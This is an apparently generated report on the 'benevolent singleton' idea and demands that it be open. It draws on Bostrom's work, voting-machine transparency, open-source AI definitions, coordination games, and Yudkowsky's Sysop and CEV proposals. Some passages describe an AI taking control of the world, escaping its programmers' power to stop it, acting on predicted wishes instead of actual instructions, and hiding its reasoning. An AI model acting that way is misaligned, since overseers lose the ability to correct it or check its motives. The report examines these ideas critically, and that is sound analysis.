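# The Benevolent Singleton and the Demand That It Be Open

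## What a benevolent singleton is and what it could mean for one to be open

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the top and can prevent anything else from displacing it. A benevolent singleton is one that aims at human good and succeeds well enough for people to have reason to want it. Much of the writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, because such a system might be able both to hold that much power and to use it well. The debate has no founding text and has run since 2001 through papers, mailing lists and forum posts. Critics repeatedly object that the best-known proposals would require humanity to trust a system it can neither inspect nor correct. Some of these critics, borrowing an idea from the software world, demand that any such system be open source. Whether the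 demand makes sense depends on what "singleton", "benevolent" and "open" mean, and the last two each have several meanings.

### Bostrom's concept

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to challenge it. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

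Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an uploaded human mind that had enhanced itself to superintelligence and taken over the world. Other cases involve no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" in his broad sense.

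A moral code could have the same effect. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another, and they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough. Once enough people have joined, outsiders do worse than followers, so they join out of self-interest until the code is universal. If the code is also detailed enough to direct society as a whole toward common goals, the result is a singleton.

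World government is therefore only one of many types of singleton. On Bostrom's account, the types share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Under an even weaker definition, in a topic entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic. It could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. He uses this example to warn against picturing every singleton as a bloated bureaucracy. But the example also raises a problem for openness, because people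 cannot question a power they have not noticed.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He thinks a good one could end arms races that independent states may be unable to stop, and that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* includes the extreme case of a singleton that destroys the civilization it has just come to rule. The stakes are high either way because Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that surveillance and other security technology might then make it permanent.

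### Three meanings of "benevolent"

In everyday speech, a benevolent ruler is one who means well, which philosophers distinguish from doing good. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines benevolence as the character trait of being disposed to act for the benefit of others, and uses beneficence for the beneficial actions themselves. Either can occur without the other. A system could sincerely aim at human good and be wrong about what people need. Another could improve everyone's life as a by-product of a goal unrelated to people, and stop as soon as the goal no longer required it.

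Moral theories disagree about whether results or motives matter more. John Stuart Mill held that an action is right in proportion to the happiness it promotes. Immanuel Kant held that a helpful act has moral worth only when the person does it from duty. Between neighbours this disagreement is largely about whom to praise, but it becomes practical when nobody can remove a ruler, because good results so far are weak evidence of what the ruler will do in new circumstances. To predict that, one would want to know the ruler's aims.

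Acceptance by the governed is a separate matter, which political philosophers discuss as legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out several rival accounts. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. John Locke holds instead that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Philip Pettit separates the quality of a social order from the way the state imposes it, so a state can be perfectly just and still illegitimate, and a benevolent singleton invites a similar charge.

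The seriousness of the charge depends heavily on which account of legitimacy one holds. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people who follow its directives act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgement. A superintelligence with reliably better judgement than ours would seem to pass Raz's test on many matters even if nobody had asked it to rule, but it would then fail Locke's. Weber's test may be the easiest to pass and the least reassuring, because a ruler with mind-control technology could produce the belief that Weber takes as the mark of legitimacy. Bostrom lists such technology among the things that could help a singleton to form.

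From here on, a singleton counts as benevolent only if it has good intentions and produces good results. People must have reason to want it, but they may not have agreed to it. Much of the argument over openness is about the difference between having reason to want a singleton and agreeing to one.

### Four things that can be open or closed

"Open" is just as ambiguous. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), who study openness in AI, point out that AI systems and their development are too complex to classify simply as open or closed. A system that governs has even more to reveal or hide than a commercial product. Writers on singletons have no settled vocabulary for this, and the division below is analytical.

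| | What people outside the system get | For a voting machine | For a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | How the system is built | Its source code and hardware plans | Its source code, trained weights, training data and stated goals |
| Open operation | What the system decides, and why | The count and the evidence for it | Its decisions and the reasons for them |
| Open governance | Who sets its goals, by what procedure and with what record | Who wrote the standards, and who examined and approved the machine | Who chose its goals, and how |
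| Shared control | The power to amend, stop or leave it | The power to change the machine or withdraw it from use | The power to change its goals, shut it down or live outside it |

Voting machines show how easily these separate. VotingWorks, an American nonprofit, has an open design, and its page *Open-Source & Transparency* links to all of its code and lets visitors follow each bug fix. In a podcast interview, KBIA's *The New (Open Source) Kid on the Block with VotingWork's Ben Adida* (2026), co-founder Ben Adida compares source code to a recipe because it lists the instructions the computer follows. When a voter fills in a bubble on a paper ballot, the VotingWorks scanner aligns a grid, finds the bubble, counts its dark pixels and compares the number with a threshold. Anyone can read the code for each step. Makers of closed machines show their code only to the certifying laboratory, which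 Adida says usually has too much code to go through every line.

But voters who can read a voting program's code still can't see how it counts their votes. In *Source availability and e-voting* (2004), Kitcat explained why he had abandoned an open source voting program after three years' work. He argued that voters have no guarantee that the code they have read is the code that runs on election day, and noted that in 2003 the manufacturer Diebold had used uncertified software in 17 Californian counties. He also cited an open source system in Australia whose developers had included a paper record for each voter to check. The government removed the record to save the cost of printers, and although the design was public, voters had no say in the decision. Eight specialists in election technology reached a similar view in Lawfare's *Open-Source Software Won't Ensure Election Security* (2017).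 They argued that to know what a machine is doing, analysts would also need the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), the hardware and the details of its fabrication, and would have to watch the machine being made, and that even then it might behave differently the next day.

A system's operation can be open while its design stays secret. For example, if an optical scanner with proprietary code reads hand-marked ballots, officials can count a sample of the ballots in public and compare the result with the machine's total. In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza give the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system." They call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed bug or tampering in its code cannot change who wins without the change being detectable. To test for this, they imagine that an adversary has secretly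 replaced all the software, and ask whether the adversary could now rig the election without fear of detection. With paper ballots and a proper audit, the adversary could not, whatever the code contains.

The maxim is harder to follow with a singleton. An election has a correct result, fixed by the votes people cast, and paper ballots record those votes independently of the machine. Nobody has an independent record of what is good for humanity against which to audit a ruler's decisions. Rivest and Virza suggest that if officials consider certifying a voting system without such a check, its maker should supply a formal proof that the software is correct, publish the source code and make it possible to prove that the machine is running that code. They write only about elections, but if their reasoning applies to a singleton, people would have to demand more of its design the less they can check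 its decisions from outside.

Texas's process for approving voting machines is an example of open governance. The state appointed Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, to the committee that advises its Secretary of State on these approvals. In CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), Appel recounts that he examined a system made by Hart and found it much more secure than older machines, though not flawless, and that the state published his report on its website. Texans can therefore learn who examined the machine, which federal standard it was examined against, and what the examiner thought. The process doesn't give them access to Hart's code or a vote on the approval, and a state could follow the same public procedure for a paperless machine whose count no one could check. According to Appel, many states do far less and mostly confirm that the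 machine has its federal certificate and can handle the local ballot.

A German case shows that people can have control over a system they cannot see into. In the 2005 federal election, some constituencies used machines that recorded votes only electronically, so neither voters nor election boards could verify what the machines had stored. After two complaints, the country's highest court declared the regulation on voting machines unconstitutional, as summarised in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). Control and visibility were not fully separate here, because the regulation and the court's reasons were public. A clearer case would be a town whose residents could remove a machine by referendum without ever learning who had chosen it.

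The judges also held that citizens must be able to examine the essential steps of the vote themselves, without specialist knowledge, and that official testing cannot substitute for this. That standard is stricter than publishing code, which in practice is open only to people who can read it. The judges still let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with.

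### Source code, weights and why one is not the other

A voting machine follows instructions that programmers wrote, but a modern AI model's behavior comes from training. Programmers write the code for a large network of adjustable numbers and for a training procedure, which runs through large amounts of data and repeatedly changes the numbers to improve the network's outputs. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. A programmer can find the purpose of a line of code that counts dark pixels by reading it, whereas a weight is a number such as 0.137, one among billions, that no one chose to mean anything.

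The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel, developers can read and change its source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from that code. The models develop behaviour that is often unpredictable and hard to explain, and even their creators have trouble repeating a training run.

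The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard meaning of "open source", which has always involved more than permission to read the code. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) requires a licence to let anyone modify the program and pass it on, without discriminating between persons or uses. The code must come in the form a programmer would prefer to work on, which rules out deliberate scrambling.

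In 2024 the Open Source Initiative extended the idea to AI. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The system's makers must also release the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model released with only its weights therefore does not qualify. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

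To use Adida's comparison, weights are closer to the cake than to the recipe. Someone who has them can run the model and adjust it by training it further, but they don't get a record of the training data, what the model's makers filtered out, or which behaviour the training rewarded.

People disagree about whether even the Initiative's three components amount to a published design. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a neural network's training data *is* its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. This reply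 is persuasive for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but less so for a system that drew its idea of human good from its training data, because the withheld portion might be exactly what people needed to see. The AI definition also does not require developers to state a system's goals, which a singleton's subjects would presumably want to know first.

A second difficulty is that the Initiative's definitions conflict with Bostrom's, though neither party raises it. Open source includes the right to build a rival, and Adida says he would love somebody to take his software and make a better voting machine. A singleton, by definition, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it could not let people run modified copies powerful enough to compete with it and remain a singleton for long. People could still be free to study the system, but they could modify it only by deciding together on changes to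 the one system, which is shared control. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West complain in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that people often apply free software's understanding of "open" to AI, and that understanding fits a singleton worst of all.

Publishing an AI system and sharing power over it are separate in today's industry too. Baack, in *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, agrees with critics that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves change who holds power, partly because training a large model costs so much. His co-speaker Kasia Odrozek wants open source communities to try out democratic ways of governing AI as well as publishing code, weights and data. A singleton would raise the same issue, but people would have no competitor to turn to and possibly no second chance to get it right. Which of these kinds of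 openness, if any, would make such a system acceptable to the people who had to live under it?

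## The case for a single benevolent authority

The argument for a singleton starts from outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid but no one can prevent alone. Bostrom names four that a world of many independent powers may be unable to prevent: arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough, and evolution in directions that nobody wants. Each can arise without malice or stupidity, because the parties are responding sensibly to their situation. An agency above them could help by changing that situation.

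### Arms races

Suppose two neighbouring states divide resources worth 10. If they are equally strong, each gets 5. Arming costs 2. If only one state arms, it can demand 9, so it ends up with 7 and its neighbour gets 1. If both arm, they are equally strong and still split the 10 evenly, but each has spent 2 and ends up with 3.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
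| A arms | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by arming instead of 5. If B arms, A gets 3 by arming instead of 1. A is therefore better off by 2 if it arms, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both arm and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both restrained. A promise to restrain doesn't help, because a state that expects its neighbour to keep the promise still does best by breaking its own. Actual military spending worldwide was $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

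With an enforcer, a state that arms has a probability *p* of being caught and given a penalty *F*. Arming still brings a gain of 2, but the average penalty is *p* × *F*, so a state does better by not arming whenever *p* × *F* is greater than 2. The penalty must exceed 2 if detection is certain, 4 if the enforcer catches half of the states that arm, and 20 if it catches one in ten, which is twice the total the states are dividing.

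No enforcer can take more than a state has, so harsher penalties can make up for poor detection only to a point. If the harshest penalty is to confiscate all 7 that a state would hold if it alone armed, the chance of detection must be above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, to deter arming. When the threat works, the enforcer never has to carry it out, and both states keep their 5.

If the first state to build a decisive weapon could take the whole 10 for good and then defy the enforcer, a penalty afterwards would be useless. The enforcer would have to find the project and stop it before it succeeded. Defenders of a singleton therefore want an agency that can see a challenge coming and is strong enough to prevent it, not just a world court that issues fines.

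### The race to colonize space

Bostrom's second problem comes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson treats space as nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. Colonists travel in "seeds", land at an oasis, build a colony and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

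The colonists can begin with all sorts of values. After long enough, though, the frontier contains only the descendants of those who moved fastest, because everyone else has fallen behind. Leaving out some detail, the number of new colonies that one colony at the very edge can expect to found is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. If *G* is above 1, the colonists have some slack. They could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, pull ahead of their rivals and still keep up their numbers, and sooner or later some of them will. Competition uses up the slack until *G* falls to 1. At that point a colony that can afford a million seeds sends them out so fast and so far that, on average, only one survives to found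 a colony. Anyone who stops to spend the resources on a good life loses their place at the front.

On this model, good intentions at the start don't determine how the race ends. Hanson (2003) argued in an email discussion that nobody takes over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton formed before the colonists left could set the terms on which they claimed new stars, and so remove the reward for getting there first.

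Bostrom cites Hanson's model as predicting that, without a singleton, the race would burn up the cosmic commons. But Hanson, who wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because few colonists stay behind the frontier to use them. The loss therefore includes both the resources racers use for speed and those they leave untouched. The result also depends on seeds making many short hops, so that selection acts over many generations. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range settlement that takes few generations and limited resources, which would give competition less time to reshape the settlers.

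### Inequality and unwanted evolution

The third problem is that one state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi writes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration might take a country already at 15 per cent, roughly the position of China or the United States, to something like 95 per cent.

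Bostrom concedes that the winner of such a race might itself form a singleton. He argues for creating one beforehand, which could lead to a fairer distribution. He doesn't say why, but one plausible reason is that before the breakthrough nobody knows who will win, so everyone has something to gain from an agreement to share. After it, the winner has little reason to honour an agreement that nobody can enforce.

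Competition can also change the competitors. Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although hardly anyone would have chosen this for humanity and no one was in a position to choose. Future digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve much faster. They might become more devoted to work or more afraid of failing at it. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

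Bostrom's remedy is for a singleton to reshape the "fitness function" by changing which traits help their bearers multiply. For example, it might limit how many copies a digital mind could make of itself. This remedy requires a singleton that can judge which changes are bad. Assadi avoids defining a future that nobody chose as a bad one, since evolutionary processes also produced much of what people value today.

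### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later gave a more urgent version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

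His main illustration is an alternate history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or remove all the glass. Most people would never use such a weapon, but in a world of eight billion, one person in a million is 8,000 people, and deterrence would not stop those willing to die.

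The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world in which:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose;
- no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake;
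- people and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Easily made bombs are only one way this could happen. A new weapon might favour whoever strikes first, which would recreate the arms race above with far higher stakes. Billions of people might each profit from doing something slightly harmful, as in a much more severe form of global warming. An experiment that careful people thought was safe might also prove dangerous.

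Bostrom doubts that the gentler remedies would be enough. He considers a complete halt to technological development unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks changing people's motives would help little against weapons that anyone can make. Since nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, he guesses that halving the number of people who would try might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

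This leaves surveillance and global governance. In a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears around their neck a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But a pandemic that killed billions could still start in one country without it. A global authority would therefore need the power to overrule states that refused to take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. It would also need the power to disarm governments, to deal with weapons that reward a first strike.

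Bostrom argues against waiting until such a technology appears. The superpowers lived with an acknowledged risk of nuclear annihilation for decades and managed only limited disarmament, and a biological discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, although he admits that this would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system will operate, which would be a limited form of shared control.

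Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but leaves out most of the case against them and gives no overall verdict. This reason supports an authority that can prevent the very worst outcomes, whether or not it is legitimate or kind. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower with the dominance to impose a solution in an emergency would theoretically be enough. The penalty in the two-state example would also work equally well if a tyrant imposed it. Defenders of a benevolent singleton therefore have to argue separately for benevolence, which matters because a bad singleton could do so much harm.

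### Why Bostrom expects a singleton

The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that a singleton will eventually form. He treats it as an open question but leans towards it. His first reason is that people have organized themselves on ever larger scales throughout history, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances and international institutions. Technologies such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI could extend the trend. A group with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could also stop others from catching up.

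Support for a singleton might instead grow as coordination problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

Assadi reads the same history more cautiously. Organizations have grown, but no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left before Earth can no longer support life. The trend makes larger political units more likely, but it doesn't show that the process will end in a single world government or that such a government would last.

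Bostrom also suggests that widespread cryptography might make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control, particularly as more of life and the economy moves online. His later paper weakens this point, because the authorities in its High-tech Panopticon could use cameras to see what people typed and what appeared on their screens, without breaking any codes. He adds that enlightened resistance might also make a singleton less likely if the costs and risks of creating one turned out to exceed the benefits.

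### Whether coordination needs a singleton

The two-state example makes an enforcer look indispensable partly because the states meet only once. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every year, each can see immediately whether the other has armed, and both will arm for good once either has cheated. A state that cheats gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, when it gets 3 instead of 5. It therefore benefits from cheating only if it values each year less than half as much as the year before. States that value the future more than that can keep the peace without an enforcer, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

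People have managed this kind of cooperation. Assadi draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside power. States have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and similar efforts for the small number of states with nuclear weapons, which is nine.

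To explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms in general, Coe and Vaynman model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to check on it. A deal holds only if the chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by what the cheat would lose when the deal collapsed, is at least as great as the expected gain from cheating. More inspection raises that chance, but it can also show the rival where the inspected state is weak. Some deals therefore fail because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would endanger the inspected state.

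They find this trade-off in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements were limited to weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

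AI may present the same difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor very large training runs. Data centres are big and visible, which makes monitoring easier. But records detailed enough to prove compliance might also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, and better analysis would let the monitor learn more from the same records. If each side expects a lead in AI to be decisive and lasting, the side that is ahead has little reason to sign.

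Future technology might make treaties stronger. States could put large sums into escrow and lose them if they cheated, or jointly build machines that enforced an agreement automatically. But such machines could be rigged. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write code for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

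Federations go further than treaties because they can coerce their members. They also blur the line between a singleton and the alternative that critics want to offer. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789), and a similar worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify. On Bostrom's broad definition, a world federation strong enough to stop any member from defecting would be a singleton, and so might a treaty system that everyone reliably enforced. Defenders can therefore reply that they count successful coordination on this scale as a singleton. This reply works, but it makes the step from coordination to a singleton true largely by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer a single ruler or machine to a federation.

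Coordination may not be necessary everywhere. If defence were strong enough, communities could ignore their competitors and live as they pleased, as the Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships able to reach them. Assadi thinks an unchosen future is hard to avoid unless there is a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. Someone who gives each of these a 50 per cent chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, should put the chance of an unchosen future at 12.5 per cent or more, setting aside extinction and AI takeover.

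The defenders' case is strongest where one failure is enough to cause disaster. If a fisher in Alanya takes someone else's spot, the others can complain the next day, but after a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen, or a single successful bid for permanent military supremacy, it would be too late to retaliate. Treaties are weakest in these cases, because prevention would require inspections so intrusive that states have good reason to refuse them. An authority that nobody could refuse could carry out those inspections, but people would then have to accept being open to inspection by a power they could not resist.

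Even so, an authority built for these cases could leave most of life alone. It could be a sovereign machine, but it could equally be a federation or an international project to build advanced AI. Supporters of proposals such as Sysop, AI Nanny and CEV need a further argument that an AI would do the job better than people could.

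## Proposed designs and what they would let people see

One argument for giving supreme power to a machine is that people abuse power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that humans evolved this tendency and that a mind built from scratch need not have it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), likewise treats "power corrupts" as a statement about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. If they are right, a singleton's safety depends on how its makers build it, so everyone else has a strong interest in knowing how they built it. Yudkowsky described two designs for a singleton, the Sysop and coherent extrapolated volition, and Goertzel described a third, the AI Nanny.

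### The Sysop

A system operator, or sysop, looks after a computer that many people share. Yudkowsky borrowed the word for a superintelligent AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke rules protecting others. Nobody could use it to kill another person, take more than their share of resources, or upload someone (copy their mind into a computer) against their will. Otherwise people might barely notice it. They could do as they pleased with the matter they controlled, but trying to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would produce an "illegal operation" error.

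Yudkowsky expected this to happen in four steps. An AI that cared about people and had far outgrown human intelligence would first develop nanotechnology as quickly as possible. It would then become the Sysop, or build one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines, and then offer every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth, permanently or while they decided. Those who stayed would still live under the Sysop, which would watch for anyone trying to take over their neighbours or create minds to torment.

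He left a Solar System without a Sysop out of the choice for two reasons. First, if many superintelligences each governed a separate community, one of them would sooner or later turn out to be an aggressor. Second, very strong defences might prevent conquest, but they would also stop anyone from intervening in a community that tortured its members.

On Yudkowsky's account, nobody would vote on whether to have a Sysop, and the programmers would not decide it either. They would only build an AI that wanted to help, and the AI would work out whether helping required a Sysop. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, he called the Sysop a prediction and not a decision.

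The programmers' power to stop the process would also end early. Yudkowsky suggested counting the improvements an AI made to itself. If 1,000 a day were normal, the AI would stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements, and would save its state and shut down at 51,000. Eventually, though, it would understand its programmers well enough to predict anything they might say. It would then follow the instructions they would have given for good reasons, whether or not they gave them.

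Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the public might have read the safety research without learning that a project was about to rely on it. He hoped that AI projects would share what they learned about making AI friendly, as far as trade secrets allowed. But he feared that news of an AI rapidly improving itself could start a worldwide panic. Unless society had grown used to the idea, he wanted a project with such an AI to call the Singularity Institute's safety adviser, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

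The writer Damien Broderick suggested gentler names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, but found the idea offensive under any name. Yudkowsky replied that such words wrongly brought in human politics. He argued that if a nonhuman mind had no wish to boss people around, its motives could protect them as solidly as a law of physics that made interference impossible. He thought the difference would matter only to human psychology. But it would also matter to anyone trying to check the protection, because people can test a law of physics as often as they like, while the Sysop's good behaviour so far would be weak evidence of its motives.

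### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a more definite proposal for what a friendly AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it would not help him. A well-informed friend could instead hand him box B, open both boxes and let him look, or quietly move the diamond to box A.

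Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's four conditions are that people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. He uses three measures to describe how far anyone can trust the result.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. In another example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium distance, at which the person might need long education and argument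 before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Fred's volition is spread out if the best anyone can predict is a 30 per cent chance that he will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. His volition is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but is still indignant when he finds box A empty.

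The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and look for *coherence* in the results, meaning strong agreement among many people, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent, so this differs from a majority vote. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp, the AI should not press cheesecake on anyone, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

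Yudkowsky calls this an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant mainly to find out what humanity would want in its place. It could replace itself with a constitution, a legislature or another AI, or shut itself down. He also expects it to turn gradually into direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

He published the paper with a notice that it was already obsolete. He had expected it to hold up until late June 2004, but it lasted two days. He had confused two questions, how to start the process and what sort of world would be pleasant to live in afterward. He now thought his rules about coherence belonged mainly to the second, because a starting process that demanded compromise might make it nearly impossible to adopt a better one. He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Outsiders who wanted to compare the system with its published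 description would have needed a newer description.

### Learnable rules and hidden reasons

Yudkowsky guessed that if people chose to live in a world run by CEV, it should work through a small set of background rules and leave the details of their lives alone. These rules would be part of how the world behaves, as ageing is. They should be understandable, and people should be able to learn them all in a reasonable time, which would make this world easier to understand than any modern legal system. This is the paper's most open-sounding passage, but Yudkowsky moved these ideas out of the starting process because they were guesses. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might or might not include openness.

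Later in the paper, in answer to a question about people who disagree with CEV, he guesses that it "would hurt us" if the system argued with humanity or even displayed its internal reasoning. He worries mainly that people who could consult an idealized version of themselves would become dependent on it. They might stop inventing their own philosophies and eventually find that they had no other way to answer a question. He also dislikes the thought of an imaginary god that argues, gives orders and demands allegiance, and writes that humanity needs "a real CEV that will shut up and help."

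The two passages are compatible, because people could learn from experience that nobody can injure anyone else, but never find out why the system adopted that rule. They would see what the system does but not its reasons, which is half of what this report calls open operation.

The worry about dependence is reasonable, but it justifies less secrecy than Yudkowsky suggests. It applies best to a system that gives moral advice to anyone who asks, and much less to a technical record that independent examiners could read, or one that the system released fifty years later.

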